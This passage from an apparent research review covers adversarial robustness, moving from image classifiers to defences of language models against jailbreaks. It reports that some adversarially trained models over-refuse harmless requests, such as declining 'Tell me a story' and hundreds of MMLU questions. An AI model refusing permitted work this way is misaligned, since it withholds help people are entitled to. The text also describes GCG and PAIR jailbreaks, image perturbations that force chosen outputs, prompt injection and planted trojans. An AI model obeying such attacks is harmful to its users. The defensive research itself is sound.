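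The best perturbation budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that this depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR pictures are tiny, so even when enlarged to ImageNet size they contain little fine detail for a robust network to miss. When the team shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to CIFAR size before enlarging them, the datasets behaved much more alike. So robust features are better for some tasks, and a developer has to find the right budget for each.

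Salman and colleagues also summarise earlier work on the features of robust networks. Adjusting an image to excite a feature in a robust network tends to produce a recognisable pattern, whereas an ordinary network needs extra constraints to avoid something like static. One can also roughly reconstruct an image from a robust network's features. Yin and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for robust networks' readable gradients. Tools for visualising ordinary networks get recognisable pictures partly by favouring low frequencies, and adversarial training may simply build in the same preference.

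### Brains and human categories

Whether robust networks match the brain better than ordinary ones depends on the measure. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used both kinds of network to predict how regions of the human brain respond to pictures, as recorded by fMRI scans of four people. Both predicted the responses about equally well. But changes too small for people to see could drastically alter an ordinary network's prediction, and had much less effect on a robust one's. The perturbations that did alter the robust networks' predictions also looked meaningful and altered other models' predictions too.

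People can't see the changes, so their brains presumably don't respond wildly to them. Robust networks are more like brains in this respect, but this is the one similarity that adversarial training directly trains. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found a benefit that is harder to explain by what the training targets. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP matched fMRI responses more closely and made it easier to identify the picture a person had been looking at.

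Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found that adversarially trained networks matched monkeys' visual cortex less closely than the ordinary networks chosen for comparison, although the adversarially trained networks agreed strongly with one another. They measured whether a network and a monkey's visual cortex lean towards the same answer on the same image, for example whether a particular boat is hard for both to tell from a car. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between monkeys and ordinary networks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in models' robust accuracy.

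*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment on images designed to make two networks disagree. When one network was robust and the other ordinary, people tended to agree with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues instead compared robust ImageNet classifiers with each other. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four leading robust models gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers.

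Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to split it from another model. The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two models agrees with any given choice. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Together with the 2020 experiment, this suggests that norm-ball training moves a network's categories towards people's, but leaves them well short of a match. Salvatore and colleagues found much the same when they measured the dimension of those categories.

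## Whether the approach carries over to language models

Much of the research on adversarial attacks has moved from image classifiers to large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. If studying norm-bounded perturbations was a good first step toward broader robustness, some of what researchers learned from it should help against jailbreaks.

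### What changes with text

PGD changes an input a little at a time, which is possible with pixel brightness but not with words. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". An attacker therefore has to search among separate combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

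A norm ball also needs a centre, which for image classifiers was the original picture. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers measured distance from that picture because the right answer depended on it. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so the rules had to keep the cat recognisable. But developers want a language model never to give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. The attacker can write the prompt from scratch and has no original to stay close to, like the person trying to unlock a stolen phone in Gilmer and colleagues' last category.

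It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. Anyone can check whether a classifier called a cat a dog, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even people struggle to judge harm without expert knowledge, for example when deciding whether bomb instructions would work.

Theory does not yet fully address these differences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025, but most of the defences have no provable guarantee. Nobody has a full mathematical account of which changes to a text preserve its meaning, and some of the main tools for proving properties of networks still work only on small ones.

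Researchers have nevertheless reused norm-ball methods in several parts of these systems. Many language-model defences scored lower in later adaptive evaluations than first reported, so the results below may overstate robustness.

### Norm balls around word embeddings

A language model turns text into numbers before processing it. It replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and these numbers can change gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put a norm ball around each embedding. For a prompt of n tokens, the attacker may add any changes δ₁ to δₙ that satisfy

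$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the budget is 0.1. The attacker may move it to (0.66, 0.88), even if no token has that embedding and so nobody could type it. Xhonneux and colleagues set the budget at 0.05 to 0.3 times the average size of a model's embeddings, depending on the model, and searched for attacks within that budget using ten gradient steps.

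The attacker in this training has a particular target. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The defender then adjusts the model f to reduce

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f(y_u\mid x_u)$$

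The first term rewards the safe answer under attack and the second penalises the harmful one. The third rewards a normal answer y_u to an ordinary request x_u, because a model trained only on the first two terms may learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT and use seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It compares the model with its original version f₀ and minimises

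$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f(y\mid x+\delta)}{f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{f_0(y\mid x)}{f_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With β = 0.25, the loss is smallest when h = 2. At that value, the model under attack favours the safe answer over the harmful one by a ratio e², or about 7.4, times the original model's ratio without an attack. Raising h above 2 increases the loss again, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

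The main advantage of CAPO and CAT over earlier adversarial training for language models is that they need less computation. R2D2, a method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, trains on real text, so it has to search for tokens to add to each harmful request. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes through the network for R2D2, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they highlight is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold.

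They then tested the models with attacks made of real text. GCG adds a suffix found by automated search, while PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request. The table shows, as percentages, how often each attack succeeded, how many harmless requests each model answered, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
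|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 90.0 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25.0 | 40.0 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 67.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75.0 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.0 | 10.0 | 99 | 56.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 61.7 |

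R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, the kind it had trained on, but PAIR still succeeded 60% of the time (the paper's text gives 40%). This resembles the image results, where networks did much better against the attack used in training than against others. Embedding training greatly improved robustness to PAIR in some models and barely improved it in others.

These rates come from only 40 harmful requests. An attack that works 7% of the time would still fail on all 40 in about one test out of 18, so a score of zero doesn't mean the attack never works. The largest models had 7 billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power to train much bigger ones.

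The perturbations themselves seem to produce the robustness. When the team trained a small model, Gemma, with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of the same model.

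This use of the norm ball needs a different justification from the one for images. The necessity argument assumed that a real attacker could make every change in the ball. Someone who can only type prompts can make almost none of these embedding changes, so robustness to them matters only if it transfers to text. Attackers who have a model's weights can alter its embeddings directly, but they have no reason to stay within the ball. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the norm limit, the embedding attack succeeded against every model they tested.

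*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the transfer by analysing a simplified transformer that learns a rule from examples in its prompt. The attacker perturbs the embeddings of the examples during training and changes the last few examples themselves during testing. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this analysis as showing why embedding perturbations help against jailbreaks, though we can't tell from a simplified model how much they help a real one.

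Other follow-ups use attacks closer to real text. The same paper describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real-text attacks to embedding training while using a similar amount of compute. The paper also reports that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones. If the constants were favourable, training on 10 added tokens could help against 100. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to further reduce the compute such training needs.

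### Refusing the wrong requests

Like robust image classifiers, which lose accuracy on clean images, robust language models can become less useful, in a way that standard tests don't detect. Chat models are designed for messages with special formatting around them, but tests such as MMLU are usually run without it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that developers had measured safety with this formatting and usefulness without it, although real users don't turn it on and off.

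With the formatting on, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that style. It also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr refused 217 after CAT, even though it answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests in the table. The two CAPO models refused two questions in total.

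Xhonneux and colleagues wrote harmless requests in the style of harmful ones and found models that refused both. This error is similar to the excessive invariance that researchers found in robust digit classifiers, because the model ignores a change that should alter its answer.

### Perturbing internal activations

The norm ball can also go deeper inside the network. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the signals that pass between layers. If f stands for the layers before the attack and g for those after it, the defender solves

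$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, expected latent adversarial training to help against attacks that developers hadn't foreseen. Later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there might set off a failure that would be very hard to trigger from the input. They didn't assume that a real attacker could reach these layers.

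Casper and colleagues first tried latent adversarial training on an image classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, using 18 of the unforeseen attacks collected by Kaufmann and colleagues. For each method, they plotted a curve of the best available combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Latent training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary norm-ball training left most saved versions of the network less robust to these attacks than before. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training helped, but Casper and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, on a network they had deliberately poisoned.

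The advantage was much smaller on text. In recognising descriptions of injuries, latent training improved on embedding training by only about 1% by a similar measure. The team also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Which method removed them better depended on the fine-tuning dataset, and some settings of both methods made the trojans more persistent. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they concede that latent training is less predictable and that the right size of perturbation is hard to choose.

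In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used latent adversarial training with an attacker that seeks a specific harmful answer. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, each with its own L2 limit, and combined this with embedding training. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The last row gives the highest success rate among six kinds of attack.

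| Measure (%) | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Most successful attack | 48.8 | 14.3 | 6.8 |

Refusal training alone made GCG attacks less successful but PAIR attacks more successful, while adding the perturbations reduced the success of both. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of latent attacks from that of embedding attacks. On Llama 2, where the team also tested embedding training alone, adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. The combined method also used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

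Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated grader to decide which attacks had succeeded. They estimate that in some cases most of the answers it marked as successes were harmless, so the true success rates may be lower. However, they could still jailbreak the trained Llama 3 model by hand. They also report that latent training helped remove trojans whose trigger they didn't know, and made it harder for a model to relearn knowledge they had trained it to forget. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how this training changes a model's internal signals for refusal.

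### Robust image encoders in multimodal models

The norm ball carries over most directly to language models that accept images. Many of these models use CLIP to turn an image into an embedding, which becomes input to the language model. The image still consists of pixels, so an attacker can use gradients to modify it, often starting from an ordinary photograph.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, wanted to replace CLIP with a robust version without retraining the language model. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, but this distorted its embeddings of other things. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, it minimises

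$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder therefore has to give every altered picture z nearly the same embedding that the old one gave the unaltered picture x. Because x is one of the allowed z, the new encoder also learns to imitate the old one on clean pictures. This training took about 0.2% of the computation originally used to train CLIP.

The team tested the encoder in LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. With the encoder trained at a budget of 4/255, LLaVA's score on a standard set of questions fell from 74.5% to 68.3% on clean pictures but rose from 0.0% to 30.5% under attacks of the same size. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. As a classifier on 13 datasets it wasn't trained on, the robust encoder averaged 61.1% clean and 32.4% robust accuracy, compared with 73.1% and 0.0%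 for the original. TeCoA had similar robust accuracy, 31.9%, but only 54.2% clean accuracy.

The largest improvement was against attacks meant to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as a link to a website or advice to sell one's stocks. These succeeded in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in none with the robust one. Forcing a chosen sentence is harder than causing a wrong answer, which helps explain why the model could resist all of these attacks and still answer most questions wrongly under attacks that only aimed for wrong answers.

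An attacker could post an altered photograph online and wait for other people to ask an assistant about it. This is a better argument for small perturbations than the stop sign, because those people see the picture and the attacker benefits if it looks normal. But the attacker can choose which photograph to post, and many people might not care about visible marks on it, so small changes are useful but not strictly necessary.

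The protection also held against perturbations larger than those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful written requests and counted how many it answered harmfully.

| Limit on the change to the picture | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

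The altered picture added only three harmful answers to the 13 that the model gave anyway, even with a perturbation limit eight times the one used in training. The robust encoder did not prevent those 13, because it protects only against changes to the picture. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that a better attack might lower the apparent robustness.

In later work, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs adversarial training, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the training of the image encoder. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compare FARE with encoders trained adversarially on a much larger scale. The 2026 paper includes models from AdvXL, the project with the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet. Developers can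 therefore now reuse the networks produced by norm-ball methods as well as the methods themselves.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues don't think such reuse amounts to progress on the main problem. They titled the 2025 version of their position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. By the time it appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, they had changed the title to say that adversarial research on language models "is not making any progress".

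They argue that researchers often can't define what they are trying to prevent. A model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has technically produced harmful text but revealed no new weakness. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone could retrain it to be wrong. The goal of unlearning has become harder to define too. Unlearning once meant removing the influence of one training example, which researchers could define and achieve exactly, but now it may mean removing all knowledge of biological weapons while preserving knowledge of biology.

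Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Adversarial training needs a strong attack at every step, and for image classifiers it can rely on automated attacks, which beat those people devise. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than algorithms do. A defender who trains against automated attacks may therefore never train against the strongest ones.

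Researchers also struggle to measure how robust a language model is. They usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge may be wrong or vulnerable to attack itself. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing every harmful answer that the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that such judges can't reliably measure robustness. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) also criticises small datasets and inconsistent methods, and concludes that the noise sometimes makes a fair comparison impossible. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may not be able to test the same system.

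These difficulties vary between problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The attack's success is often easy to define, since researchers can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. But they can't list everything the attacker might write.

Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving vaguely defined problems while more limited ones remain unsolved, but they don't conclude that everyone should return to the limited ones. They accept research that aims either to expose real security weaknesses or to gain scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state in each paper which aim they have. They think an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be worth publishing if the danger is clear, but that researchers who seek understanding should choose problems they can define formally.

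### A secret key as a test problem

Schwinn and colleagues also favour simpler sub-problems with measurable results. In one of their examples, researchers train a model to withhold a key, and an attacker tries to make the model reveal it.

A computer can compare the model's answer with the key, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is harmful. If the key is a random six-digit number, an attacker who learns nothing from the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. A consistently higher success rate means the model is leaking information. Different teams could test their defences on the same task, as they do on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation budget.

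The key defines success but doesn't limit the attacker, who can still write any prompt. Rando and colleagues mention possible limits, such as a fixed number of tokens before the request or a bounded change to a sentence. Shared software would also help make results comparable, and *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers a toolbox for research on language model robustness.

Critics can object that such narrow problems widen the gap between research and real threats. A key is one fixed string, whereas people can express dangerous knowledge in many ways or assemble it from harmless answers. A filter that blocks the exact string would solve the literal problem but teach researchers little. Researchers could also count disguised versions of the key as leaks, but they would then have to decide which versions count. R2D2 illustrates the risk of optimising one measurable target. It stopped every GCG attack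 in the test but failed against most PAIR attacks and refused most harmless requests. However, Xhonneux and colleagues found these failures with other measurable tests, so the example also supports using several narrow problems instead of one.

Another objection is that a model doesn't have to be secure on its own. Companies surround their models with filters and monitoring, and may only need to make successful attacks rare. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But an attacker who can make a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The layers may also share weaknesses, which would let more attacks through. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems protect users, but worry that these systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly.

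Filters on language models have an advantage over filters on images, because a harmful request or answer usually has a meaning that a filter can look for, while a small pixel perturbation means nothing to a person and can't be recognised by its content. A filter on the output can also ignore how the attacker phrased the prompt. Some researchers therefore think jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images. A language model should never explain how to build explosives, whereas an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a rule about meaning is hard to specify completely, and that earlier detectors for adversarial images also looked effective until researchers designed attacks against them.

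Solving a limited problem first may also take too long. Work on norm-bounded perturbations has lasted more than a decade, while the capabilities of language models can change within months, so a solution might arrive after developers have moved on to different systems. This objection is stronger against perfecting a defence for one model than against developing general methods. Xhonneux and colleagues applied the 2017 formula for adversarial training to language models seven years later, and needed to change little more than the set of perturbations and the loss.

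There is some evidence that language models have become more robust even though no limited version of the problem has been solved. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they think the improvement is mostly in average cases and that determined attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes modern language models as vulnerable to jailbreaks and notes that testing before release regularly misses failures. It recommends more adversarial training and better attacks for testing, along with other safeguards where a model's robustness remains uncertain.
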